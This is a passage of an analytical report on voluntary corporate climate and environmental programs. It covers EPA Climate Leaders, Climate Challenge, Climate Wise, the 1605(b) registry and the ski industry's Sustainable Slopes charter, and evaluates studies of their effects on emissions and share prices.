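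The missing goals are a more serious problem. Of the 35 companies that joined in 2002, 13 still had no goal and were about a year late or more. Four of those 13 had not begun negotiating. Five of the 16 companies that joined in 2003 also had no goal, though any that joined at the very end of that year still had a few weeks left. Some companies had understandable reasons. One was waiting for a lawsuit that would affect its emissions to end, and another faced regulation that could make an ambitious goal harder to meet.

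The EPA had no written policy for members that fell behind. Officials told GAO that they could call a company, send it a letter or remove it from the program. They had never removed one, but they expected to write to two companies that did not seem to be working on their reports.

The officials thought it better for the environment to keep working with a company that was making an honest effort. This is reasonable if the company is struggling with its data. But a company could also use the program's logo for years without promising any reduction, and Lenox proposes expelling companies for this kind of free-riding. GAO recommended a written policy on the consequences of delay. EPA officials had said they would start on such a policy soon, but the agency did not comment on the recommendation. It replied that membership had grown to 85 and that five companies had met their goals.

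### Why the goals are hard to compare

The goals ranged from General Electric's 1 percent cut in worldwide emissions over eight years to a 40 percent cut by the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices over five. Three companies promised to reach net zero, which they could do by offsetting their emissions. Twenty-nine of the 38 goals covered only U.S. or North American operations, and the other nine covered operations worldwide.

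Ranking the goals by percentage would be misleading, because companies measured different things. Nineteen promised to cut their total emissions, 18 to cut their emissions intensity, and IBM to do both. Most companies with intensity goals measured emissions per unit of physical output, such as a barrel of beer, but four measured them relative to a financial figure.

Pfizer promised to cut its emissions per dollar of revenue by 35 percent in seven years. If its revenue grew by 54 percent in that time, it could meet this goal without reducing its total emissions. General Electric's goal was only 1 percent, but it applied to total emissions. A company that grows by 3 percent a year for eight years ends up about a quarter larger, so to cut its total emissions by even 1 percent, it has to cut emissions per unit of output by more than a fifth.

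Both kinds of goal may still have led to lower total emissions. The EPA expected five members to reach their goals in 2005 and projected that four of them would also cut their total emissions, although only one had promised to.

### How investors reacted

If membership required nothing of a company, investors should have ignored it. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, tested this by examining share prices when companies announced that they were joining. For each company, they used the previous year's prices to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They then calculated the part of each day's return that the market did not explain:

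abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* and *b* come from the previous year's prices. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement through the day after. They left out announcements that coincided with other major news about the company, such as its earnings.

Companies that joined Climate Leaders lost an average of 1.0 percent of their market value over the three days. Of the 58 companies in this comparison, 39 saw their share prices fall and 19 saw them rise. When members later announced their reduction goals, they lost another 1.1 percent on average, though this figure comes from only 16 companies. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn also studied companies that endorsed the Ceres Principles, a broad environmental code with no specific targets, and found no clear change in their share prices.

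These figures exclude announcements made in the fall of 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. Excluding them is defensible because share prices were extremely volatile, but it greatly affects the result. Across all the announcements in the study, including those about Ceres, the average loss is 0.73 percent without the fall of 2008 and 0.20 percent with it, and the smaller loss could easily be due to chance. The 16 excluded announcements must therefore have come with an average gain of nearly 3 percent.

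If the losses are real, the simplest explanation is that investors expected members to spend money they would not otherwise have spent. This counts against the view that membership was an empty gesture. The lack of a reaction to Ceres fits this explanation, and so does the second loss, when companies announced their goals. Investors apparently doubted that every member would set a demanding goal, which was sensible when about half of the members had no goal in late 2005. If they had been certain, they would have taken the cost into account when a company joined and learned little from the later announcement.

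Prices could also have fallen for other reasons. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn point out that joining might suggest a company has fewer profitable investments to make than investors had thought. Some investors may also have worried less about the cost of cutting emissions than about what else the managers would spend money on. The losses were larger at companies whose rules gave shareholders less power, and these companies were also more likely to join.

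The size of the losses somewhat supports these other explanations. The median company that joined was worth $27.5 billion, so a 1 percent loss would be $275 million. That seems like a lot for a program that charged nothing and that companies could leave at any time, as 11 of the 181 members eventually did. Some members said that cutting emissions paid for itself. EPA's *Basic Information* quotes an IBM executive who claimed that the company had saved more than $100 million since 1998 by conserving energy.

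Keele and DeHart (2011), in *Partners of USEPA Climate Leaders*, also studied share prices around the announcements. They found an average gain of 0.56 percent on the day, which was not statistically significant, and significant losses over two of the three periods they examined. They conclude only that joining did not help a company's share price. Their results mostly agree with Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn's, but this is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the two studies probably share many announcements. The gain on the day also fits poorly with the idea that investors were worried about costs, since the news should have had the most effect then.

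Competitors' share prices, which Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn also checked, show no sign that investors expected membership to help hold off regulation. If they had, competitors' shares should have risen when a company joined, because competitors could free-ride on its membership. But the shares barely moved. When a member announced a goal, its competitors' shares fell in 13 of 15 cases. Investors may have taken the goal as a sign that regulation was coming, but the average loss of about half a percent could be chance.

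Even a perfect study of share prices could show only what investors expected. A company could lose 1 percent of its value when it joined and then miss its goal, or meet a goal it would have met anyway.

### Whether members' emissions fell

In 2005 the EPA estimated that members were preventing the equivalent of 8 million metric tons of carbon emissions a year, less than half of 1 percent of the American total. EPA's *Benefits of Partnership* later put the figure at more than 11 million tons. Neither number measures the program effect. The first is the sum of the average yearly reductions the EPA expected from the first 35 companies with goals, and the second is based on the assumption that members would meet their goals. Both calculations are like crediting the imaginary paint program with its members' entire 20 percent cut before they had made it.

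Reductions were also hard to attribute to any one program, because 60 of the 74 members belonged to at least one other voluntary EPA program. IBM belonged to 11 others. GAO warned that the government could count the same reduction several times.

The counterfactual also changed. In 2002, government forecasters expected the country's emissions intensity to fall by 14 percent over the following ten years without any new policy. By 2006 they expected a fall of 17 percent, largely because energy had become more expensive. Higher prices also gave members more reason to save fuel, which probably helped some of them meet their goals.

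Researchers have used confidential census data to compare members of two other voluntary climate programs, Climate Wise and the 1605(b) registry, with similar companies that did not join. No published study seems to have done this for Climate Leaders, which leaves open whether the program had an effect. Researchers did look for an effect of 33/50, though they disagreed about what they found.

Self-selection would be a serious problem for any such study. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn found that companies were more likely to join if they had more environmental strengths, such as pollution prevention programs, or if their shareholders had filed resolutions on climate change. Those shareholders might have pushed for emissions cuts even without the program.

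The master's thesis *Lessons Learned from EPA's Climate Leaders Program* (Futran, 2011) comes closest to an evaluation of the whole program. Futran interviewed four EPA employees and nine people from member companies. The companies valued the free advice and the standard method of counting emissions, and the EPA employees believed that the program had contributed to significant reductions. However, Futran acknowledges that most of the companies that agreed to an interview were large, profitable and already committed to environmental work. The EPA judged the program's progress by how many companies had joined, submitted inventories and set approved goals, all of which a company could do without reducing its emissions.

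### How the program ended

On September 15, 2010, the EPA announced that it would phase out its services to members over the following year, according to FMLink's *EPA to transition Climate Leaders to state or private sector programs* (2010). The agency encouraged members to move to programs run by states and private organizations, which it said were now good enough to replace its own. It also cited the country's first mandatory rule on reporting greenhouse gases, which had taken effect that January.

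The decision surprised many members. The EPA told them roughly a month before their annual meeting, and some told Futran they had kept their plane tickets so they could yell at the EPA in person. Even the employees who ran the program day to day had no say in it, according to Futran's interviews. Several people thought the Obama administration wanted to look tougher on industry than its predecessor. They may be right, but they were guessing at the motives of officials above them.

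The EPA did not say that the program had failed to reduce emissions, so its closure is little evidence of whether it worked. The closure does show that a new administration can end a voluntary program with a letter, which is a risk for companies that invest in one. Futran suggests that agencies should plan a program's end from the beginning and tell members what will replace it.

### What happened when reporting became mandatory

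The new rule created the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which covered facilities that emitted more than 25,000 tons a year, whether or not their owners cared about the climate. The EPA published their emissions data. By one estimate, facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the data became public. Companies seem to have compared their facilities with their competitors' and reduced emissions partly because they worried about future legislation. Measuring emissions without publishing them does not appear to have had this effect.

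If this is right, the weakest part of Climate Leaders was the emissions inventory, which was also the part members completed most often. By November 2005, most members had measured their emissions, but only about half had promised to reduce them. Members had to publicize their goals and achievements, but the EPA's list of commitments did not include publishing the inventory. Members would have had difficulty comparing themselves with competitors anyway, because only around 3 percent of publicly traded companies ever joined.

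Climate Leaders has no figure comparable to the 7.9 percent, so we cannot conclude that mandatory reporting achieved more than the program did. The rule may also have worked as well as it did because companies expected stricter laws to follow, which they had less reason to expect in 2002.

The rule is easier to evaluate than a voluntary program because companies could not choose whether it applied to them. Power plants are especially useful because records of their carbon dioxide emissions cover the years before and after the rule and include plants too small to fall under it. Researchers can therefore use difference-in-differences with the smaller plants as the comparison group, though small and large plants may respond differently to changes in, for example, fuel prices.

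A researcher could still use similar records to partially test Climate Leaders. GAO used an EPA database to calculate that ten members with power plants produced 17.9 percent of the carbon dioxide from American electricity generation in 2000. Those members' plants could be compared in the same way with the plants of power companies that never joined.

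## Climate Challenge, Climate Wise and the federal registry of greenhouse gas reductions

Researchers have made similar comparisons for three older American climate programs. In Climate Challenge, electric utilities promised the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Climate Wise was an EPA program aimed mainly at manufacturers. The third was a federal registry where companies and other organizations could record their emission reductions. It is usually called 1605(b), after the section of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 that created it. All three were part of President Clinton's 1993 plan to return the country's emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and no accident prompted any of them.

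### What the utilities promised

Electric utilities had reason to worry about regulation in 1993. Power generation produced about 40 percent of the country's carbon dioxide, and the Clinton administration, which had just failed to get an energy tax through Congress, was considering tradable emissions permits. Delmas and Montes-Sancho's *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* describes Climate Challenge as the industry's attempt to make such laws unnecessary. The Department of Energy encouraged the idea, stating that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation" and suggesting that early reductions might count as credit against future requirements.

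The industry's associations signed a general agreement with the department in 1994, and utilities began signing their own the next year. By 2000 there were 124 of these agreements, covering about 60 percent of the electricity that utilities had generated in 1990.

*Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Heo, Krutilla and Good, 2009) lists six kinds of pledge that a utility could choose from. Four were emissions targets, including one for emissions per kilowatt-hour. The other two were pledges to carry out particular projects or to contribute to an industry initiative, so a utility could keep its pledge while its total emissions grew. Members had to report to the department every year, but they faced no penalty for missing a target and could leave at any time.

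Heo and colleagues think binding limits on carbon dioxide were unlikely in the near term, which would make the regulatory threat behind the program fairly weak. Utilities may still have taken the threat seriously, because power plants run for decades and their owners have to think about laws that are a long way off.

### How the main study worked

In an early evaluation, Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider found that Climate Challenge had no effect on emissions. But they looked only at large utilities east of the Rocky Mountains from 1995 to 1997. Until the program ended in 2000, Delmas and Montes-Sancho followed 133 investor-owned utilities that emitted 75 percent of the power sector's carbon dioxide.

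They divided the utilities into three groups. The 61 early joiners signed up in March 1995 at an official ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore, after more than a year of negotiations over the terms. The 21 late joiners signed up between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998. The other 51 utilities never joined.

The analysis had two stages, to deal with self-selection. The first stage estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out, given its size, its spending on regulatory proceedings, how its state's members of Congress voted on environmental issues, and similar factors. The second stage used these probabilities in place of actual membership:

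change in emissions rate = *a* + *e* × probability of joining early + *l* × probability of joining late + other measured influences + chance

The emissions rate is tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, and the change is from one year to the next. If *e* is negative, early joiners improved more than utilities that did not join, and *l* gives the same comparison for late joiners.

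### Members against non-members, and early against late

When Delmas and Montes-Sancho treated all members as one group, they found no significant difference between members and non-members. They estimated a reduction of 0.086 tons per megawatt-hour, with a standard error of 0.085, which is too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a sizable cut.

The result was clearer when members were split into early and late joiners. Early joiners had an estimated reduction of 0.252, significant at the 5 percent level. Late joiners had an estimated increase of 0.056, which could easily be chance.

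The size of the early joiners' improvement is hard to believe, though its direction is more believable. Delmas and Montes-Sancho calculate that a utility with the average rate of 0.67 tons in 1995 would have reached 0.418 tons in 2000 by joining early, a cut of 38 percent. They subtract 0.252 once, as if it were the change over five years. But they model yearly changes, and five yearly reductions of 0.252 would add up to 1.26 tons, almost twice the average utility's starting rate.

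Even the direction of the result depends on an assumption. Early joiners tended to have higher regulatory expenses and to operate in states whose representatives voted for environmental laws. The second stage doesn't control for either, so it assumes that they affected emissions only by making a utility more likely to join. A utility under such political pressure might have cut its emissions without any program, and the estimated effect of Climate Challenge would then include reductions that the pressure caused.

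The model could also understate the program's effect because it holds constant the share of electricity that each utility generated from fossil fuels. Members could keep a pledge by generating more from nuclear or renewable energy, and the estimate would not include those reductions.

### Why late joiners would free-ride

Climate Challenge already had a good reputation by the time late joiners signed up. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members had promised cuts equal to about 45 percent of what the United States had pledged under the 1992 climate treaty. A utility that joined after this could expect to share the credit and could assume that nobody would notice if it contributed nothing.

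Staying out of the program had become embarrassing. In 1995 the Council on Economic Priorities, a nonprofit group, put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Companies could easily avoid such criticism by signing an agreement.

Late joiners were also under less scrutiny. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that they faced no more political pressure than utilities that never joined, and that they were less likely than early joiners to belong to the Edison Electric Institute, the main trade association. Before joining, they had spent a smaller share of their budgets on environmental protection than early joiners or utilities that never joined. They probably still had plenty of cheap improvements to make, so low effort seems a likelier explanation for their lack of progress than limited opportunity.

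The October 1996 announcement can't explain all of this. Utilities signed only 18 of the 124 agreements after the ceremony, and seven of those 18 date from the end of 1995, before the announcement. Late joiners also had less time to show results. A utility that signed in 1998 had two years, a short time for a company that has to rebuild power plants. Delmas and Montes-Sancho don't report a direct test of early against late joiners, since their model compares each group only with non-members.

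Still, Bi and Khanna found the same pattern in 33/50, where only the plants that joined in the first year showed a clear benefit. The EPA often recruited well-known companies first and hoped that others would follow. In Climate Challenge others did join, but they seem not to have followed the early members in cutting emissions.

Early joiners may have put up with this because they had more to lose if the program collapsed, and a public walkout would have drawn attention to its weakness.

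### Cleaner fuel and rising totals

Heo and colleagues, in a draft study, looked at individual power plants instead of whole utilities. They followed 358 plants from 1990 to 2006 and separated two ways to lower emissions per unit of electricity:

CO₂ ÷ electricity = (CO₂ ÷ heat from fuel) × (heat from fuel ÷ electricity)

The first factor on the right falls when a plant burns a cleaner fuel, such as gas instead of coal, and the second falls when the plant wastes less heat.

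While the program was running, members' plants switched to cleaner fuel, but their emissions per unit of electricity did not fall significantly. Either the plants became less efficient or the improvement was too small to detect. After 2000, members improved on both measures. This might be a delayed effect of investments made during the program, but it could also reflect a lasting difference between members and other utilities.

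Members' total emissions rose throughout. Heo and colleagues point out that several states opened their electricity markets to competition in these years, which gave utilities a reason to burn cheap coal. New limits on sulfur dioxide discouraged some plants from burning coal. According to an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells, written about ten years after the registry opened, the power sector's greenhouse gas emissions had grown 27.5 percent since 1990, compared with 17.6 percent for the whole economy. Emissions per unit of electricity had fallen slightly, largely because utilities were using more natural gas.

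### Climate Wise, the registry and the census

Climate Wise required more of companies than the registry did. A company had to estimate its emissions for a starting year, set a goal for 2000, list the actions it would take and report on its progress. The starting year could be any year from 1990 on, so a company could count cuts it had made before joining. The EPA offered free advice by phone and a checklist of improvements, such as fixing steam traps and making boilers more efficient. Climate Wise had more than 600 member companies at its peak, and around 2000 the EPA merged it into Energy Star, its energy efficiency program.

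The registry recorded the reductions that participants reported but did not require any. Climate Challenge and Climate Wise are hard to evaluate because nobody collected emissions data from the companies that did not join.

Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, used confidential Census Bureau records of how much individual manufacturing plants spend on fuel and electricity. They matched 377 of the 671 Climate Wise participants to the census by name and zip code, which gave them 2,311 plants. For the registry, they matched 83 of 383 participants, with 1,791 plants. Most of the participants they could not match were not manufacturers, such as utilities and city governments.

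Participating plants were larger than most and growing faster, so the average plant in the census would have been a poor comparison. So for each year, the researchers estimated how likely every plant was to join, given its sales, growth, energy costs, industry and region. They paired each plant that joined with the non-participant whose estimated chance was closest, then compared how the two plants' spending changed over one, two and three years.

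The researchers also tried to correct for unrecorded reasons for joining, using the distance to the nearest EPA regional office and local membership in an environmental group, but neither predicted well who joined. The resulting estimates for Climate Wise ranged from a 76 percent fall in electricity spending to an 82 percent rise, depending on the year a plant had joined. They sensibly ignored these estimates and relied on the matched pairs.

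### The effect on fuel and on electricity

Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that neither program changed spending on fuel or electricity by more than 10 percent, and that the effect was probably under 5 percent. Their more detailed results differ between fuel and electricity.

| | Fuel spending | Electricity spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate Wise | No clear effect | A rise of 3 to 5 percent that disappeared after two years |
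| 1605(b) registry | No clear effect | A fall of 4 to 8 percent that lasted at least three years |

The fuel results matter more for the emissions companies produced on their own sites. Only one of the 36 median estimates for fuel was statistically significant, compared with six of 36 for electricity.

The registry asked only for a report, yet oddly it did better than a program with goals and free advice. Most organizations that used the registry also belonged to other voluntary programs, so its better result may have another cause. The rise in electricity spending under Climate Wise is also strange. Some plants may have replaced fuel with electricity, or the matching may not have fully allowed for how fast the participants were growing. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih's *Corporate Environmental Behavior*, the final report on the project, discounts the rise and concludes that Climate Wise had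 "at most a negligible effect on emissions."

That conclusion goes a little too far, because spending on energy is an imperfect measure of emissions. A plant that switches from coal to gas can emit less without spending less. The spending data also leave out gases that don't come from burning fuel, and some chemical companies in Climate Wise reportedly made large cuts in one of these, nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas.

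When a company joined Climate Wise, the researchers counted all of its plants as participants, as some studies of 33/50 did. More than nine in ten of the Climate Wise plants in the sample were probably included this way, so the program could still have had a large effect at a few of them.

The researchers attribute the small effects to the price of energy, which has always given companies a reason to use less fuel. A company that releases a toxic solvent may never have thought about how to stop, but it has probably already made the easy fuel savings.

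### How a utility can report cuts while its emissions rise

The census study could not cover utilities, which were the registry's most important users. Reductions in direct emissions reported to the registry grew from 63 million metric tons in 1994 to 277 million in 2004, equal to nearly 4 percent of the country's emissions. The electric power sector reported more than any other sector.

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reductions that utilities reported with their actual emissions. About 60 percent of participating companies had increased their emissions, while nonparticipants tended to reduce theirs, according to *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, a University of Michigan press release about an earlier version of the study.

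The registry's rules made this possible by letting companies report on single projects instead of their total emissions. Suppose a utility upgrades one coal plant and saves 300,000 tons of emissions. In the same year, it runs its other coal plants harder and emits an extra 800,000 tons. Its total emissions rise by 500,000 tons, but it can truthfully report a reduction of 300,000 tons to the registry.

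A company could also choose whether to compare a project with its emissions in a past year or with its own estimate of what would have happened without the project. A utility that built a gas plant could say that it would otherwise have built a coal plant and report the difference as a reduction, even though the new plant added to its emissions. Comparing a project with what would have happened without it is right in principle, but the utility made that estimate itself and did not have to have it checked by an outsider.

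Rising emissions alone don't prove that the reported projects were worthless, since the utility in the example would have emitted even more without the upgrade. Participants were also larger than other utilities, and their emissions were already growing faster. Emissions per unit of electricity are a fairer measure for a growing company, but participation made no measurable difference there either, according to Morgenstern and colleagues' summary of the 2007 version of the study. Lyon and Kim suggested that participation may be a form of greenwash, an attempt by companies to look greener than they are. The evidence fits that explanation, but it doesn't show what the companies intended.

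Requiring companies to report does not fully solve the problem. According to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), which summarizes a study of the later mandatory reporting rule, emissions rose by at least 25 percent at some small power plants the rule exempted. Companies may have moved some generation to plants whose emissions they did not have to disclose.

In 2002 President Bush tried to improve the registry by telling the Department of Energy to recommend reforms, and he promised transferable credits to companies that could show real reductions. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) gave participants somewhat less freedom in how they reported. The credits had been dropped by then because, according to Lewis (2025) in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*,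 written for a free-market advocacy group, the department concluded in 2005 that it had no authority to award them. In May 2025 the department proposed to rescind the reporting requirements too.

### The Inspector General's review

The EPA's internal watchdog reached a similarly skeptical view of a different set of programs. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reduction Programs Have Limited Potential* (2008) covers 11 of them:

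- Four dealt with methane from landfills, coal mines, natural gas systems and manure.
- Five dealt with industrial gases from making aluminum, magnesium, semiconductors and refrigerants, and from high-voltage electrical equipment.
- Two reduced or reused waste. One was WasteWise, and the other promoted uses for coal ash.

The industries involved accounted for about 7.5 percent of the country's emissions. The review did not cover Climate Leaders or Energy Star. Climate Challenge and the registry belonged to another department.

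The auditors concluded that the programs were unlikely to cut more than 19 percent of the emissions projected for these industries in 2010. They used the EPA's estimates of how much each industry could cut at a given cost, and counted only reductions with no net cost because a voluntary program can't make companies spend money. Of the projected 448 million tons, those reductions came to 86 million, which is a little over 1 percent of national emissions. Including reductions that cost up to $15 a ton would have raised the possible cut to 43 percent.

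The 19 percent figure optimistically assumes that companies make every cut that would pay for itself. But it may also be too pessimistic, because companies sometimes volunteer to make cuts that cost them money. For example, the EPA estimated that magnesium producers could make no reductions at no cost, yet the companies in the magnesium program had promised to eliminate their emissions of sulfur hexafluoride, a very potent greenhouse gas, by the end of 2010.

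The programs reported reductions of 125 million tons for 2005, but the auditors warned that the data behind this total might be unreliable, because they found weaknesses in how eight of the 11 programs collected it. In the semiconductor and refrigerant programs, an outside firm combined the companies' figures before passing them to the EPA, so the agency couldn't check any single company. All members of the aluminum program reported their results, but only 12 percent of WasteWise's did. Most programs had modeled their reporting rules on the 1605(b) registry, although the EPA said each had since developed stricter methods.

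None of the programs' written agreements set a consequence for failing to report. The EPA agreed to review how it dealt with members that didn't report, and said that the mandatory reporting rule it was drafting would improve the data. It defended the programs' results by noting that American methane emissions were 11 percent below their 1990 level, but this is only a before-and-after comparison.

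Program managers told the auditors that they would lose members if they demanded specific targets, past emissions data or the right to verify reports. They were probably right, but a member that never reports adds little to a program except its name on the list. The managers had made adding and keeping members their goal.

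## Sustainable Slopes, the ski industry's environmental charter

The EPA or the Department of Energy sponsored all the programs described so far, but the ski industry wrote Sustainable Slopes for itself. The National Ski Areas Association (NSAA), which represents American ski resorts, published this environmental charter in June 2000. No accident prompted it. The best-known evidence against the charter is a 2004 study in which ski areas that had signed it got worse environmental grades than those that hadn't. The charter was weak, but the grades depended heavily on whether a ski area had expanded, and the charter did little to restrict expansion.

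### What ski areas signed

NSAA spent nine months collecting comments. It invited more than a thousand people to contribute, and about 200 did, including officials from the EPA and the Forest Service and members of two Sierra Club chapters. Twelve organizations, including the EPA, the Forest Service and the Department of Energy, became partners, which meant they supported the work and offered to help with it later.

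The charter contains principles in 21 areas, such as snowmaking, recycling and wetlands, and lists options for each. For ski lifts, the principles are to reduce energy use and to use cleaner energy where possible, and the options include efficient motors and renewable power, but NSAA set no amount or deadline. NSAA meant the charter to go beyond compliance, but some of the principles require very little. One is to "meet or exceed" water quality rules, which a ski area can do just by obeying the law.

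Ski areas that endorsed the charter committed to carrying out its principles over time. NSAA suggested next steps, such as naming a contact person, auditing operations and reporting progress, but it did not require outside checks and set no penalty for ski areas that did nothing. It had some reason to be lenient, because it wanted every ski area to join eventually, including small local hills with little money.

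Many members did not report on their own performance. According to Trellis' *Ski Industry Releases Environmental Report*, NSAA had 173 endorsers at the time of its second annual report, and 90 of them completed the self-assessment. The 2004 report covered only 62 resorts, about a third of the membership. According to SAM Magazine's *Ski Areas Measure Environmental Conservation for 2003* (2004), those resorts claimed to have cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 322,020,059 pounds (about 146,000 metric tons), nearly half of it by reducing the demand for transportation. This total includes only the resorts that chose to report, and it doesn't show how much they would have cut without the charter.

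### What the Forest Service was planning

Ski resorts in the American West depend on the federal government more than most businesses do. About 90 percent of them are on land leased from the Forest Service, according to Jeff Berman of the conservation group Colorado Wild, quoted in Trellis' *Ski Areas Graded on Environmental Practices*. Most therefore need the agency's approval to cut new runs.

In the late 1990s the Forest Service was revising its land use plans, as a 1976 law required. Environmentalists favored drafts that would have restricted skiing. One proposal for the White River National Forest in Colorado, which contains Vail, Aspen and Breckenridge, would have banned all ski area expansion. *Is greener whiter?* (Rivera 2011), a book chapter on these events, describes the charter as one of the strategies the industry used to resist the stricter plans.

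The timing fits this account, since NSAA's board adopted the charter's mission statement in October 1999. NSAA gave other reasons, including its guests' concern for the environment and the industry's dependence on snow, but these are compatible with worry about the Forest Service.

If Rivera is right, Sustainable Slopes was launched without a disaster but under a regulatory threat. The most serious proposed restriction was on land, while NSAA was offering improvements in energy, water and waste. Companies in 33/50 could prepare for the rules they expected by keeping their promises, but a ski area that installed efficient lift motors was no better prepared for a ban on new runs. NSAA also wrote in the charter that the principles could not fully address when and where new ski areas should be built.

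The industry seems to have avoided the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *In certain surveys on ski resorts, it's not easy being green* (2003) reports that the new White River plan set aside 51,500 acres for downhill skiing, down from 93,000 in the 1984 plan. Resorts in the forest were using fewer than 20,000 acres, so they still had room to grow. It is unclear whether the charter contributed to this, because property developers, recreation groups and local politicians also fought the stricter drafts.

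### The study of western ski areas

Rivera and De Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, examined which western ski areas joined the program in its first years and how well they performed. They measured performance with grades for 2001 and 2002 from the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, an alliance of conservation groups that published a yearly scorecard. The edition of November 2002 graded 70 western resorts. (Duhigg, in *Ski resorts not so green*, reports a sample of 175 resorts, but that is roughly the program's whole national membership.)

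Ski areas were more likely to join if they faced more federal oversight or stronger environmental demands from state agencies, local groups and public opinion, which fits Rivera's later account of why the charter appeared. Members tended to get lower grades than non-members. Rivera and De Leon attribute this to free-riding, which the program did nothing to prevent because it had no specific standards, outside oversight or sanctions. They also criticized the EPA and the Forest Service for lending their names to the program, according to Grist's *New Report Blasts Ski Industry’s Voluntary Environmental Program*.

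The result is a correlation, and self-selection could produce it even if the charter changed nothing. A resort that wants to cut runs through untouched forest has a good reason to sign a green charter, because the Forest Service has to review the plan and local environmental groups will probably oppose it. The same plan earns the resort a low grade. A resort with no plans to expand has less reason to sign and gets a better grade.

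Correcting for self-selection might not solve this problem. For example, federal oversight helps predict which ski areas join, but it is a poor basis for the correction because resorts that want to expand probably attract more oversight.

The grades also measure a ski area's performance in a given year, not its improvement since joining. The coalition published its first scorecard in 2000, the year the charter appeared, so nobody could check whether future members had already been doing worse before then.

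The group of non-members may have been small as well. NSAA's original list of endorsers includes about 80 ski areas in the West, more than the coalition graded in 2002. The list includes all five of the lowest-ranked resorts on the first scorecard, such as Copper Mountain, which scored 19 percent, and four of the top five, such as Sundance, which scored 90.5 percent. The ten best resorts in SAM Magazine's *SACC Releases Environmental Grades* (2004) had all endorsed the charter in 2000. These results are compatible with Rivera and De Leon's finding about the average member, but they suggest that the finding depended on a few non-members with decent grades, and that a skier could learn very little about a resort from its membership.

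### What the scorecard measured

Most of the first scorecard's 11 criteria concerned effects on land, including expansion into undisturbed forest, real estate development and damage to wildlife habitat. One criterion covered recycling, water and energy conservation, and pollution reduction, and another covered traffic and emissions. Duhigg reports in *Ski resorts barely make eco grade* that a resort's expansion over the previous five years determined 70 percent of its grade in the 2003–2004 edition.

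This weighting could produce odd results. Northstar-at-Tahoe in California had won awards for its waste management six years in a row and was testing biodiesel in its buses. It got an F in 2002, partly because it had opened 200 acres of ski runs two years earlier and planned to build more housing.

High Country News' *Ski areas get greener* reports that Vail came last in the 2003–2004 edition, mainly because of a huge expansion in 1999 and 2000. The coalition was entitled to count the expansion when judging Vail, but Vail had largely settled on it before the charter existed, so it is poor evidence of what Vail did as a member. Vail's earlier decision counted against it, whereas companies in 33/50 had a head start.

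NSAA objected to the 2004 study on these grounds. Its policy director, Geraldine Link, argued that the grades left out the central elements of Sustainable Slopes: energy use, water conservation, waste handling and transportation. She also found it ironic that Rivera and De Leon had criticized NSAA for lacking an independent audit and then relied on the coalition's unaudited data. The researchers answered that no other third-party information existed, according to SAM Magazine's *Academics, Areas Differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004).

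Link's first objection is mostly right. The scorecard included the subjects she named, but they counted for much less than expansion. However, the charter has principles on wildlife, forests and wetlands, and under it, ski areas are supposed to avoid outstanding natural resources when planning new trails, "to the extent practical." A member that cut runs through important habitat was arguably breaking its commitment.

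The researchers' answer explains why they used the grades but doesn't make the grades a better measure. Still, NSAA had little standing to complain about the lack of better data, because it had designed the program without outside checks. Its own figures came from its members and were no more independent than the coalition's.

Link had earlier called the scorecard a publicity stunt and accused the coalition of rewarding resorts that answered its survey and giving failing grades to some that its members were suing. Berman, who chaired the coalition, denied any bias and accused NSAA of discouraging resorts from answering. Link replied that NSAA didn't tell its members what to do, though it did educate them about the survey's bias. Only about half of the resorts responded. The coalition could learn about expansions from public records, but it had far less information about a resort's recycling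 or boilers if the resort wouldn't describe them.

The quarrel was partly about priorities. Berman thought that recycling could not make up for destroying old forest, while Link argued that resorts were businesses and could not promise never to grow. Berman may well be right about the environment, since a resort that cuts into a forest probably does more local damage than it can undo by recycling. His scorecard could therefore be a good guide for skiers even if it is a poor test of the charter.

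### Results after five years

Rivera and de Leon, joined by Koerber, studied the program again in 2006 using data for 2001 to 2005. *Is Greener Whiter Yet?* assessed the parts of environmental performance separately, which partly answers NSAA's complaint.

| Area of performance | Members compared with non-members |
| --- | --- |
| Overall | No evidence of better performance |
| Managing expansion | No evidence of better performance |
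| Managing pollution | No evidence of better performance |
| Wildlife and habitat | No evidence of better performance |
| Conserving natural resources | Better |

Members did better only at saving water and energy, which is close to what Link called the heart of the program. If the charter had any effect, it should have appeared there, because these savings also save a resort money. But if the charter was the reason, members should have done better on pollution too, and they apparently did not.

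The result on conservation may also depend on who answered the coalition's questions. According to Outside's *What Good Is the Ski Area Scorecard?*, which describes a later edition, the questions about buildings, water, energy and snowmaking came from the voluntary survey. A resort that refused to answer could lose points if the coalition found no public information about it. Members that had an environmental manager and data prepared for NSAA may have found the survey easier to complete.

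The follow-up found no evidence that members did better, which is more favorable to the program than the first study's finding that they did worse. Part of the change could be due to timing. The coalition counted expansions in its grades for about five years, so those that resorts completed before the charter would have dropped out by 2005.

*Is greener whiter yet?* (Rivera, 2010), a chapter based on the same period, examines whether the program helped the industry avoid stricter rules without improving its environmental performance. The evidence fits that suspicion better than it fits NSAA's claims of substantial progress, but all of it comes from one team of researchers and one disputed scorecard.

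### Proposals for a stricter charter

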